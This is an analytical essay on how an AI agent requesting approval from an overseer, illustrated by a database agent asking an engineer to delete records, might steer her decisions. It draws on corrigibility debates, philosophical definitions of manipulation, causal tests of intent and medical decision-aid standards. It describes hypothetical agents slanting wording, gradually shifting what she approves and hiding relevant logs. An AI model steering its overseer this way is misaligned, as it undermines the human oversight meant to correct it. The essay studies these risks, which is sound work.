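An overseer's views change, so someone has to decide which version of her must approve. Armstrong's essay describes a billionaire who is becoming senile and wants his valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime. But the billionaire underestimates how senile he is, and his picture of his younger self is badly wrong. The valet could try to serve the man as he is now, as he used to be, or as he imagines he used to be.

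Dai argued that neither the original person's approval nor the current person's is a satisfactory standard. If the original person's approval counts, nothing corrects the agent after a mistake. Once it has wrongly convinced the engineer that old records are worthless, the only person available to correct it now believes they are. If the current person's approval counts, she can correct the agent, but the agent can also change what she approves of, and so change the standard it is corrected toward.

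Suppose the agent's requests start at 20 lines long, and the engineer will accept any request up to 5% shorter than the ones she is used to. The agent shortens its requests by 5% every month and tells her each time. After two years they are about 6 lines long (20 × 0.95^24). She has approved every cut, though she would have refused the whole reduction if the agent had proposed it at the start. If she had compared every request with the original 20 lines, the requests could never have fallen below 19 lines, but she also could not have shortened them further after discovering that half the lines were useless.

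Christiano chose the current person because only she can make the process self-correcting. He acknowledged that the agent, the person herself or anything else in the world could shift her values. He wanted the agent to influence them only in ways she wants, so that she is no worse off than if she had reflected without the agent.

Dai worried that small errors in the agent's understanding of what the overseer wants could compound. He also pointed out that people may have little or no idea how they want their values to change. In that case, the values they end up with depend largely on what the agent tends to do, and may be very different from those they would have reached through their own reflection.

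The two eventually agreed that corrigibility alone leaves these problems open, but disagreed about how serious they are. Christiano guessed that shifts in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries have caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will. Even if he is right, an overseer's position is unusual because her judgement is supposed to check the same agent that is influencing it.

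### Asking how to ask

If people have no settled view on how they want an agent to influence them, the agent could ask. Another commenter suggested this for the billionaire who wants to choose a charity. Ideally, the valet would list all the ways he could convince the billionaire and ask which one he endorsed. But the way the valet presented the list could influence the answer too. He could first ask how to present it, but the wording of that question could also influence the answer, so he would have to ask about the wording first, and so on.

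The regress is less damaging if each further question is harder to slant. Suppose the engineer approves 90% of deletions when the agent writes "remove" and 40% when it writes "permanently delete". By choosing the wording, the agent can change the approval rate by 50 percentage points.

Now suppose it has to ask her which wording to use. If it puts this question one way, she picks "remove" 60% of the time, and if it puts it another way, she picks "remove" 40% of the time. Her approval rate is then

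0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

in the first case, and

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%

in the second. The agent can now change the rate by only 10 points.

More generally, let *d*₀ be the most that wording can change the answer to the original question, *d*₁ the most it can change the answer about how to ask, and so on. If each question offers two options and the agent respects every answer, its remaining influence after *n* extra questions is

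*d*₀ × *d*₁ × … × *d*n.

A third question as hard to slant as the second would reduce the agent's influence to 2 points. The regress never ends, but further questions would soon make little difference. The engineer could also settle the matter once and apply her answer to hundreds of requests.

The calculation depends on people having steadier views about how they should be asked than about the decision itself. If the agent can completely determine the engineer's answer about how to ask, *d*₁ is 1 and the extra question achieves nothing. This can happen when being asked in a certain way leads her to endorse it.

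Suppose 3 in every 20 proposed deletions would make some customers lose their discounts, and only the access log shows this. The agent could send brief requests, with a one-line description and a recommendation, or full requests, with the log and all the options. Affected customers complain to a support team that never traces the problem to the deletions.

| After a month with 20 requests | Brief requests | Full requests |
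|---|---|---|
| Time the engineer spends | 40 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Harmful deletions she approves | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful deletions she knows the agent proposed | 0 | 3 |
| What she tells the agent to send | Brief requests | Full requests |

With brief requests, she remembers a month of quick approvals in which nothing seemed to go wrong, and sees no reason to spend five times as long. With full requests, she remembers three mistakes that she would have missed without the log. Let *F*(*s*) be the way of asking she would endorse after a month of being asked in way *s*. Both ways satisfy

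*F*(*s*) = *s*,

so both are self-endorsing. An agent that chooses how to ask in the first month has also chosen what she will say she wants in the second.

One of the two is better. An engineer who had tried both, and knew about the customers who lost their discounts, could make a much better-informed choice. But if the agent asks only whether she is happy with its requests, she will say yes either way.

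### Why approval has to come first

After a month of brief requests, the engineer approves of their influence on her partly because of that influence. Carroll and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a recommender system turns a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he then wants conspiracy material.

Relying on approval afterwards can even favour more effective manipulation. Suppose a mildly slanted argument has a 30% chance of convincing the engineer that old records are worthless, and a heavily slanted one has a 90% chance. If she is grateful when she is convinced and complains when she isn't, the chance of a complaint falls from 70% to 10% as the slant gets worse. A complaint would still be useful evidence that something was wrong, but the company could learn very little from her gratitude.

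If the overseer approves or rejects an influence beforehand, she judges it by beliefs and values that it has not yet changed. Christiano's test already works this way, because he objects to attempts to influence him in ways he does not "currently endorse".

The overseer can't approve each piece of information in advance, because an agent that asks permission to tell her there is no backup has already told her. She therefore has to approve kinds of influence, for example by asking the agent to mention anything irreversible first. She may also not know what to ask for. An engineer who has never found a problem in an access log might not ask to hear about the log.

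It also matters whether the overseer gives approval before the agent has started to influence her. When the agent shortened its requests by 5% a month, the engineer approved each cut in advance, but by the later approvals, earlier cuts had already changed what she was used to. To avoid this, the company could seek approval from engineers who have not yet worked with the agent, or agree on standard forms for requests before the agent starts work.

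### What AI companies tell their models

Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. The draft should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", and it aims for systems that stay firmly under human control (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). An agent under this kind of control could still steer its overseer a good deal by obeying every refusal but wording its requests so that refusals were rare.

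Anthropic comes closer to Christiano's test in its constitution for Claude, which treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Claude can apply this check to every query without interrupting anyone. The check would probably rule out holding a question until Friday because the engineer is tired then. But it relies on Claude's own comfort, whereas Christiano wants the person's approval. An agent with skewed judgement could be comfortable disclosing what it was doing, as Dai's example shows, and an agent can't disclose an influence it hasn't noticed. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

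OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values listed in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In an earlier version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". In the 2025 version, OpenAI also drew a red line against using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and the red lines have not changed, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

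Mowshowitz quotes a new passage from OpenAI that is directly relevant to requests for approval. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, a model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may predict what the user would eventually decide, but it must not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

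This combines two of the standards. The model uses its guess about a better-informed user to choose which considerations to raise, and the actual user then decides. The model still has to choose how strongly to press each consideration. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so give models little guidance on difficult cases.

The engineer who has come to prefer brief requests would be one such case. The agent may predict that she would choose full requests if she knew what the brief ones had left out. Under OpenAI's rule, it shouldn't switch to full requests based on that prediction. It could tell her that the access log contained warning signs about three of last month's deletions, and let her decide whether she still wants brief requests.

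## Whether manipulation requires intent

Suppose the agent tells the engineer about last month's warning signs because it expects her to ask for full requests from then on. It chose what to say for the effect on her, but few people would call that manipulation. Another agent might use a misleading phrase it picked up in training, without expecting any particular answer. Some accounts of manipulation are based on why an agent chose its query and others on how the query affects the overseer's answer, so whether either agent counts as manipulative can depend on the account used.

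### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that definitions of manipulation depend on four concepts:

- A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training.
- It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
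- Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Its influence is harmful, on one definition, if the person would have been better off on balance without it.

Harm and covertness are both hard to build into a definition of manipulation. If manipulation has to be harmful, an agent's slanted request for permission to delete something doesn't count when the deletion happens to cause no trouble. Covertness is hard to measure, because asking engineers whether an agent tried to influence them can prompt them to say yes.

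Incentives are easier to define. Tom Everitt and colleagues use diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over the engineer's answer if its query can affect its reward by way of that answer:

query → answer → reward.

An agent rewarded for finishing tasks has an incentive to influence the engineer's answer whenever it needs approval to finish. An agent rewarded only for summarising logs accurately has no such incentive, because the engineer's answer does not affect its score. Path-specific objectives remove the incentive by not rewarding the agent for effects it has through the engineer's answer.

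An agent with an incentive to manipulate may still not do so, for instance because it had too little data or training to learn how. Manipulation also does not require an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human writing can pick up manipulative behaviour from the text.

### A causal test of intent

One test for intent is whether the agent would have chosen the same wording if wording had no effect on the answer. This adapts a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), under which, roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action had no effect on it.

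Let *q* be the query the agent sent, *q*′ a plainer one it could have sent, and *A*(*q*) the engineer's answer to *q*. In the simplest case, the agent intended to affect her answer if

E[*U*(*q*, *A*(*q*))] > E[*U*(*q*′, *A*(*q*′))] and E[*U*(*q*, *A*(*q*))] ≤ E[*U*(*q*′, *A*(*q*))].

The first condition is that the agent expects to do better with *q*. The second is that it would do at least as well with the plain query if that query got the same answers as *q*.

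In the earlier example, the slanted query has an expected score of 8.3 and the plain one 6.0. If the plain query also got approval 90% of the time, it would score 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The agent would then have no reason to slant its query, so it slanted the query in order to affect the answer. A different agent might gain nothing from approval and write "remove an unreferenced column" only because the phrase is short. It would still prefer that phrase if both wordings got the same answers, so it did not intend to affect the answer.

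The simple version fails when an agent has two reasons to slant a query. Suppose the slanted query takes no extra effort and earns a bonus of 0.1 for being short. It now scores 9.3, and the plain query would score 9.2 even if it got the same answers. The agent would keep the slanted wording for the extra 0.1 points, although approval accounts for nearly all of that wording's advantage.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the same problem with the example of Louis, who plants a bomb to kill two people. He would still plant it if either death were already certain, so the simple test implies that he intended neither. They instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all settled in advance. For Louis, this set contains both deaths. For the agent, it contains the answer and the length of the query, so the agent intended to affect both.

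Whether the agent appears to have intended to influence the answer also depends on which alternatives its choice is compared with. If two slanted wordings of a question are equally likely to get approval and the agent picks the shorter one, comparing only those two suggests that it cared about length. The comparison has to include a neutrally worded question to show that the agent wanted approval. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the alternatives may include what society regards as the moral choice, which would allow for this comparison.

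Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that the earlier paper's definition of which particular outcome an agent intends can imply that the agent intends things it can't influence. Suppose that, out of 100 engineers, 50 would approve whatever the wording, 40 would approve only because of the slant, and 10 would refuse either way. Under the corrected definition, the agent intentionally causes approval only among the 40.

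Ward and colleagues also propose a test for intent that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. When they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple.

The equivalent for the database agent would be to tell it that the engineer has already approved the deletion but still wants a description for the record. If the agent switches from "remove" to "permanently delete", it probably chose the first word to get approval.

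The test can mislead, though. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named them, or that the name made it weigh avoiding harm more heavily. Similarly, telling an agent that approval is certain might make it describe the deletion more carefully because nobody else will be checking.

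### Hidden influence, mistakes and carelessness

Philosophers disagree about what a manipulator has to intend. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. By this definition, an agent manipulates an engineer if it saves its requests for Friday afternoons because she is tired then, unless it tells her what it is doing.

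Robert Noggle thinks a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake, such as adopting a belief or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty. On this view, an agent can choose its words for their effect without manipulating anyone. If it mentions the missing backup first because it expects this to make the engineer refuse, it is steering her without trying to make her reason badly. An agent that sincerely overestimates the legal risk of keeping old data isn't manipulating her either, since it believes what it wants her to believe.

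Other accounts require less. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators needn't be aware that they intend to manipulate, as long as they are pursuing some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Michael Klenk holds that manipulators want a particular response and don't care whether their methods reveal reasons for it, and that the influence doesn't have to be hidden. On Klenk's account, an agent that writes "unreferenced" because the word gets approvals manipulates the engineer even if there are good reasons to approve, because it didn't choose the word to show her those reasons.

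Carelessness may be easier to establish in an AI system than an intention to mislead. If a company rewards its agent for approvals and never checks whether engineers understood the requests, the company has little basis for expecting the agent's wording to show engineers the reasons for or against approving.

### Whether to leave intent out

Tarsney defines manipulation by where a statement leads people and deliberately leaves out intent. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions at all. Even if they agreed, it would be hard to identify a particular system's intentions, because the introspection and long experience that help people understand each other don't help much with an AI system. His main reason is the practical one that a system able to persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He concedes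 that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances.

Berger thinks this concession matters a great deal. He is writing about deception, but much of his argument also applies to steering. He objects that definitions based on behaviour count ordinary errors as deception. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, when there isn't one. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as evidence. The statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, but the model has only repeated what it learned.

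Berger reserves the term "strategic deception" for cases that meet three conditions:

1. The system causes someone to believe something false, or prevents them from learning that it is false.
2. The system itself represents the claim as false.
3. It acts as it does because it wants the person to hold the false belief and expects its behaviour to produce it.

To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he requires only states that function as beliefs and desires. These states must also combine flexibly, so that a system with the same goal but different information would behave differently. A thermostat meets this requirement in a very limited way, because its behaviour depends on both the measured temperature and the set temperature. An opossum that feigned death whenever it saw a predator would not meet it.

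Flexibility matters because a system that keeps track of what its listener believes can adapt its deception to each person, which makes it more likely to succeed. Berger accepts that persuasive systems are dangerous whatever their inner workings, but argues that strategic deception is a better sign of that danger, with fewer false alarms. But his definition covers only part of what an overseer should worry about, because a request sent on a Friday afternoon can influence her answer without giving her any false beliefs.

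Berger also argues that developers should look inside models, since skilled deception may look just like honesty from outside. Researchers already use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model represents a statement as true. Similar work suggests that models represent what characters in a story believe. Berger considers it an open question whether models also represent how their outputs will affect a listener's beliefs, and whether that representation guides what they write.

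Researchers could look for signs that the database agent is predicting the engineer's approval while it chooses its words. They could then apply the causal test inside the agent by suppressing that prediction. If the words changed, they would have good evidence that the agent was steering her.

### Four cases

Suppose the engineer would want to keep the discount column if she knew everything relevant. The agent's request could go wrong in four ways:

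1. Steering that works: the agent calls the column "unreferenced" because it expects the word to get a yes, and it does.
2. Steering that fails: the agent uses the word for the same reason, but it makes engineers suspicious. They open the access log and refuse.
3. An unintended but systematic shift: training on approval has made the agent use the word often, and approvals rise. The agent makes no prediction about the answer.
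4. An accident: a display fault cuts off the sentence about the access log in one request, and the engineer approves.

| Case | Did the agent intend to affect the answer? | Was it careless, in Klenk's sense? | Is the message manipulative by Tarsney's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering that works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering that fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systematic shift | No | Arguably | Yes |
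| Accident | No | No | Yes, as displayed |

Tarsney defines manipulation by what a statement tends to do. The failed attempt doesn't count because the word leads engineers towards the answer they would endorse. It would count if the word misled most engineers, even if this one saw through it. Accounts based on intent treat both cases as attempts to manipulate. Ward and colleagues accept the principle, from Hal Ashton's work on legal definitions, that intent should not depend on success. A company that watched only the results would see engineers making better decisions and would have no reason to suspect that the agent might try a different word later.

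The accident, by contrast, misleads the engineer as effectively as deliberate steering. The company should fix the display, but the accident is not evidence about the agent.

The systematic shift is the hardest case to classify because the causal test gives different results for the agent and for its training. The agent would use the same phrase even if wording had no effect on the answer, so it doesn't intend to steer. But training made the misleading phrase common because of its effect on engineers. In the earlier model of learning, the phrase would have stayed at 1% of queries if engineers had approved both wordings equally often.

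Carroll and colleagues want a concept of intent that separates chance behaviour from behaviour that is part of a "deliberate, systematic pattern". The shift is systematic but not deliberate. Berger would treat it as a reflex, like flattery that a model has learned because contradicting users led to bad ratings. He would reconsider if the agent adapted its wording to what each listener was likely to believe. A company could test for this by checking whether the agent drops the word with engineers who distrust it. The models that Williams and colleagues trained had more than a fixed habit, because they singled out the 2% of users who were vulnerable.

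The engineer's decision needs protection from the shift whether or not anyone calls it manipulation. If approvals rise from 50% to 60%, engineers approve 100 more of every 1,000 proposed deletions, and that data is lost even if the agent didn't intend the shift. Intent matters more for choosing a remedy. If the word is only a habit, the company can ban it or stop rewarding approval. An agent that wants approval would have a reason to find another word that works, which is why Soares and colleagues doubted that penalties for manipulation would be enough.

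### Whether the agent should care about the answer

Developers could try to build an agent that doesn't care which answer it gets. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a system that supplies relevant information but has no preference about what people end up wanting. He thinks this design fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well, but rejects it because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands.

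Byrnes expects the most important use of advanced AI to be discovering new and unintuitive things and explaining them to people. He wants a system like a "disagreeable nerd" for this, one that notices when people are confused and works out how to correct their misunderstanding. Such a system plans what to say based on how it will affect people's beliefs, and changing people's beliefs often changes what they want.

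The same problem arises in a simple request for approval. Suppose the engineer reads "no references in the code" and concludes that nobody uses the data. An agent that didn't care what she believed would have no reason to correct her. A helpful agent would tell her that the access log contains recent reads, and could easily predict that she would then refuse.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the system should aim for people to understand the evidence fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it because of some bias, the system would not try to work around the bias. The causal test shows how this differs from wanting a particular answer:

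| Situation | An agent that wants her to understand | An agent that wants her to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She has refused but misunderstands the log | Keeps explaining | Stops |
| She understands the log but hasn't decided | Stops | Keeps arguing |

So an agent can, in principle, care whether its overseer understands without caring what she decides. This is harder in practice because the agent can't explain everything, and to choose which facts to explain, it has to consider which ones could change her answer. The reads in the access log matter because they raise the risk from 2% to 17%, and she should refuse if it exceeds about 3%. The agent can still consider her decision without preferring either answer. Developers could check this by giving it some cases in which the missing fact favours deletion, such as a recent backup, and seeing whether it explains those facts as readily as ones that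 favour refusal.

Another commenter would let AI systems influence people's beliefs on questions they have asked, as long as the systems don't consider what those people will do as a result. A system concerned about the likely result should say so openly in a note instead of framing the discussion to change that result. The commenter accepts that this would make systems less useful. If the database agent thought the deletion was a mistake, it could describe the deletion plainly and state its objection separately.

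A third suggested test is whether people's decisions still depend on what they want. An agent that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt its arguments until even people who hate horses agree. With honest advice, people who want different things should often reach different decisions. For example, engineers who care most about customers' privacy might delete old records that others would keep. The test is less useful when the facts settle the matter, since every engineer should refuse to delete those records if the billing system needs them.

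Byrnes doubts that any of this gives a precise definition. He thinks people call an action manipulated when they trace it back to someone else's free will, and that this idea becomes less coherent the better an agent can predict people. He also notes that people tend to describe their own influence as counsel or inspiration, so an agent that wanted to avoid manipulation might just describe its actions in kinder terms.

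The causal test avoids some of this difficulty. An agent that can predict every answer still passes if it would have sent the same query whatever answer it predicted. How the agent describes its influence doesn't affect the result. But the test can't identify an agent that is sincerely wrong, which was Wei Dai's worry about honest persuasion. If the agent has misread the access log, the engineer would find the error only by checking the log or asking someone else who had checked it.

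## How medicine defines balanced information

Patients choosing a treatment usually can't check the facts for themselves either. They depend on a doctor who knows more than they do, often has a view about which treatment is right, and must decide how to describe the options. Work on this problem goes back decades. Researchers have tested how wording affects patients and doctors, courts have ruled on which risks a doctor must mention, and an international group has written standards for balanced information.

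### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. They had to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some of them read how many people out of 100 survive each treatment, and others read how many die:

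| | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 90 survive, or 10 die | All survive, or none die |
| After one year | 68 are alive, or 32 have died | 77 are alive, or 23 have died |
| After five years | 34 are alive, or 66 have died | 22 are alive, or 78 have died |

Neither treatment is better in every way. Surgery kills a tenth of patients almost at once, but more patients are alive five years after surgery than after the other treatment.

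Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when they read about survival, and 44% did when they read about deaths. They suggest this is because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems more important than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. Unlike in the disease problem, the survival wording made people more willing to take a risk. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. Surgery was also more popular when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of survival or death.

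Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, a third of whom were studying medicine. Of the students who read about survival, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected the medical students too.

But some of the students who read about deaths had misunderstood the numbers. They added 10, 32 and 66 and got 108 deaths out of 100 patients, when the 32 already included the first 10. Macchi and Zulato then gave 180 other students either the original running totals or a version that listed how many more people died in each period:

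| How the text listed deaths | Chose surgery after reading about survival | Chose surgery after reading about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals (10, 32, 66) | 64% | 22% |
| New deaths in each period (10, 22 more, 34 more) | 73% | 71% |

With the second version, the gap almost disappeared. In a third experiment, 430 people read only about deaths. Among those who saw running totals, 17% chose surgery and 52% thought the numbers were wrong. Among those who saw the new deaths in each period, 69% chose surgery and 11% thought the numbers were wrong.

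Much of the original effect may therefore have been a misunderstanding that better writing can prevent. Macchi and Zulato consider this only one possible interpretation, and earlier attempts to remove the effect by listing each period separately had mixed results.

Simpler numbers don't remove every framing effect. Researchers in Geneva sent the results of an imaginary drug trial to every doctor there and to 1,121 recently discharged patients. Some read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one. Others read that 4% and 6% died, or that the new drug cut deaths by a third. According to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), the wording biased doctors about as much as patients. People judged the drug most accurately when they saw all three descriptions.

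These decisions were all imaginary. *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, by Siminoff and Fetting, followed 100 real decisions about further treatment for breast cancer and found no significant link between how outcomes were framed and which treatment patients chose. The study compared consultations as they happened, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. But patients who can question a doctor at length may depend less on the wording of any one sentence.

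### Which risks a doctor must mention

*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court decision, is the leading British case on what doctors must tell patients. Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic women have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her doctor didn't mention this risk because most women who heard about it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. The complication occurred, and Montgomery's son was born with serious disabilities.

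British courts used to ask mainly whether a responsible body of doctors would also have stayed silent, but the Supreme Court replaced this with a test based on the patient. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. For example, a 1% risk of numbness in one finger could be decisive for a violinist, even though it might not matter to most people.

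Montgomery's doctor withheld a true fact because of the choice it would probably lead Montgomery to make. Under the new test, that effect was a reason to disclose the fact, since a fact that leads most patients to choose differently is one they find significant. The test doesn't require knowing what the patient would have chosen without the doctor's influence, or what the patient ought to choose.

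The UK Supreme Court also said that a doctor does not meet the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information she can't be expected to understand, or by getting her signature on a form. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage a patient's health, but not to stop her from making a choice they consider unwise.

This is much clearer about which facts a patient should hear than about how to present them. A surgeon who says that 90 out of 100 patients survive an operation discloses the same risk as one who says that 10 out of 100 die.

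### The standards for decision aids

More detailed rules apply to decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the options for a medical decision and help patients work out what matters most to them. Decision aids supplement a consultation. *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* explains that they don't advise people to choose one option over another. The collaboration began work in 2003. It first produced a 74-item checklist, then a 47-item instrument for scoring aids, and later a shorter set of minimum criteria. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) introduces an update that treats balanced information and the communication of probabilities as separate subjects.

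Several items in the original checklist limit how an aid's author can influence the reader:

- The aid lists the available options, including doing nothing, and describes what usually happens without treatment.
- It shows the good and bad features of each option in equal detail, with similar type, order and statistics.
- It gives event rates, meaning how many people out of a stated group have an outcome over a stated period.
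- It uses the same denominator, period and scale when it compares options, so readers don't have to compare 1 in 25 over a year with 3 in 200 over a decade.
- It describes outcomes in both positive and negative terms, such as how many people survive and how many die.
- It says how uncertain the probabilities are.

It matters that the options include doing nothing, because a patient choosing between two drugs may not realise they might need neither. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, counts "no change" as an option in its summary *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*.

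Giving both wordings doesn't necessarily balance their effects. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people who read both survival and death rates leaned towards surgery, as did those who read only survival rates. In one experiment covered by *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, people who read only negative wording found a more toxic but more effective treatment less attractive than people who read positive or mixed wording did. The case for using both is that readers get a fuller picture and the author can't choose the wording that favours a particular treatment.

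### What "halves your risk" means

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a drug halves the risk of a stroke. This is a relative risk, and its importance depends on how likely a stroke was to begin with:

absolute reduction = risk without the drug × relative reduction.

A drug that "halves your risk" of stroke can have a large or small benefit, depending on how high the risk was to begin with. If 200 out of 1,000 similar people would have a stroke over the next five years without the drug, it prevents 100 strokes. If only 10 would, it prevents 5, and 200 people have to take it to prevent one stroke.

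Suppose the patient's risk is the lower one, and the drug also doubles the risk of serious bleeding, from 10 in 1,000 to 20. An aid that followed the standards could show her this table:

| Out of 1,000 people like you, over five years | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Have a stroke | 10 | 5 |
| Do not have a stroke | 990 | 995 |
| Have serious bleeding | 10 | 20 |
| Do not have serious bleeding | 990 | 980 |

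Without such rules, the same numbers could support different leaflets. The manufacturer could write that the drug halves the risk of stroke and adds only one percentage point to the risk of serious bleeding. A critic could write that it doubles the risk of serious bleeding and lowers the risk of stroke by only half a percentage point. Both statements are true, but each uses a relative figure for the outcome the writer wants to stress and an absolute figure for the other.

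The table doesn't tell the patient what to do. If strokes and bleeding are all that matter to her, and she considers a stroke *w* times as bad as a serious bleed, the drug is worth taking when

5 × *w* > 10,

so *w* has to be more than 2. A patient who has watched a parent live with the effects of a stroke might put *w* at 10 and take the drug. Another might put it at 1 and refuse.

### Why an aid may change what people choose

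Suppose 100 patients hear only that the drug halves the risk of stroke, and 80 of them take it. Only 50 of those 80 consider a stroke more than twice as bad as a serious bleed, and none of the 20 who refuse the drug do. So 70 of the 100 have made the choice that fits their values. If all 100 then read the table and choose according to their values, the number taking the drug falls from 80 to 50, and all 100 choices fit.

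The table has shifted the result by 30 percentage points from what patients would otherwise have chosen. An aid that left 80 people taking the drug would have had no overall influence, but 30 of those people would be taking a treatment they had good reason to refuse.

Researchers who evaluate decision aids therefore look mainly at whether patients understand their options and choose in line with their values. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, treat these as their primary outcomes, and which option people choose as a secondary one. Their review for Cochrane covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Every trial compared a decision aid with usual care, which could be general information or no aid at all:

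| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 |
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 |

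If 40% of patients would otherwise make an informed choice that fits their values, a ratio of 1.75 would raise this to 70%. Confidence in this result is only moderate, because few of the trials measured it. The evidence is stronger that patients gain knowledge and judge risks more accurately.

Patients who never learn about an alternative may have nothing to regret, like the engineer who was content with brief requests. This could explain why decision aids had no effect on regret, even if they lead to better choices.

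Earlier editions of the review found that aids changed some choices. In the 2014 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, people with an aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery over more conservative treatment and 13% less likely to choose a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) put these reductions at 14% and 12%. On the later estimate, if 30 out of 100 patients would normally choose surgery, about 26 would with an aid. The data were consistent with anything from a 25% reduction to none, so the effect on surgery is less certain than the effect on knowledge.

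*Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, which combines results from earlier reviews, found that decision aids improved knowledge of cancer risks and the benefits of screening but had no significant effect on how many people went for screening. The estimate is still consistent with a moderate increase or decrease.

A fall in operations doesn't show whether the aids were fair. If surgeons had been exaggerating the benefits, better-informed patients should choose surgery less often. But operations would also fall if the aids exaggerated the risks. To tell which happened, researchers have to check what the patients believed and wanted.

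Checking what patients want is harder than checking what they know. According to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, decision aids help patients "construct" their values as well as clarify and communicate them. Suppose an aid asks a patient to rate how much she fears cancer before asking how she would feel about incontinence. She may then give more weight to cancer, and a choice of surgery would fit the values she reports. If the aid helped form those values, the fit is weaker evidence that the aid was fair. Recording her values beforehand would avoid this problem only if they were already settled, and Slovic's experiments on preferences suggest that people often don't have settled values.

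### Who decides what counts as balanced

A decision aid can follow every rule about presenting numbers and still mislead readers by its choice of which outcomes to report. An aid on prostate cancer screening could report deaths from prostate cancer, deaths from any cause, or the number of men left incontinent by treatment. If it left out incontinence, it could cover the outcomes it did include in equal detail and still omit the main reason some men refuse the test.

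The test in *Montgomery* offers a partial answer, because an aid's developers can find out which outcomes patients consider significant and include those. But patients differ, and an aid that included every outcome that mattered to anyone would be too long to read, so someone still has to decide what to leave out.

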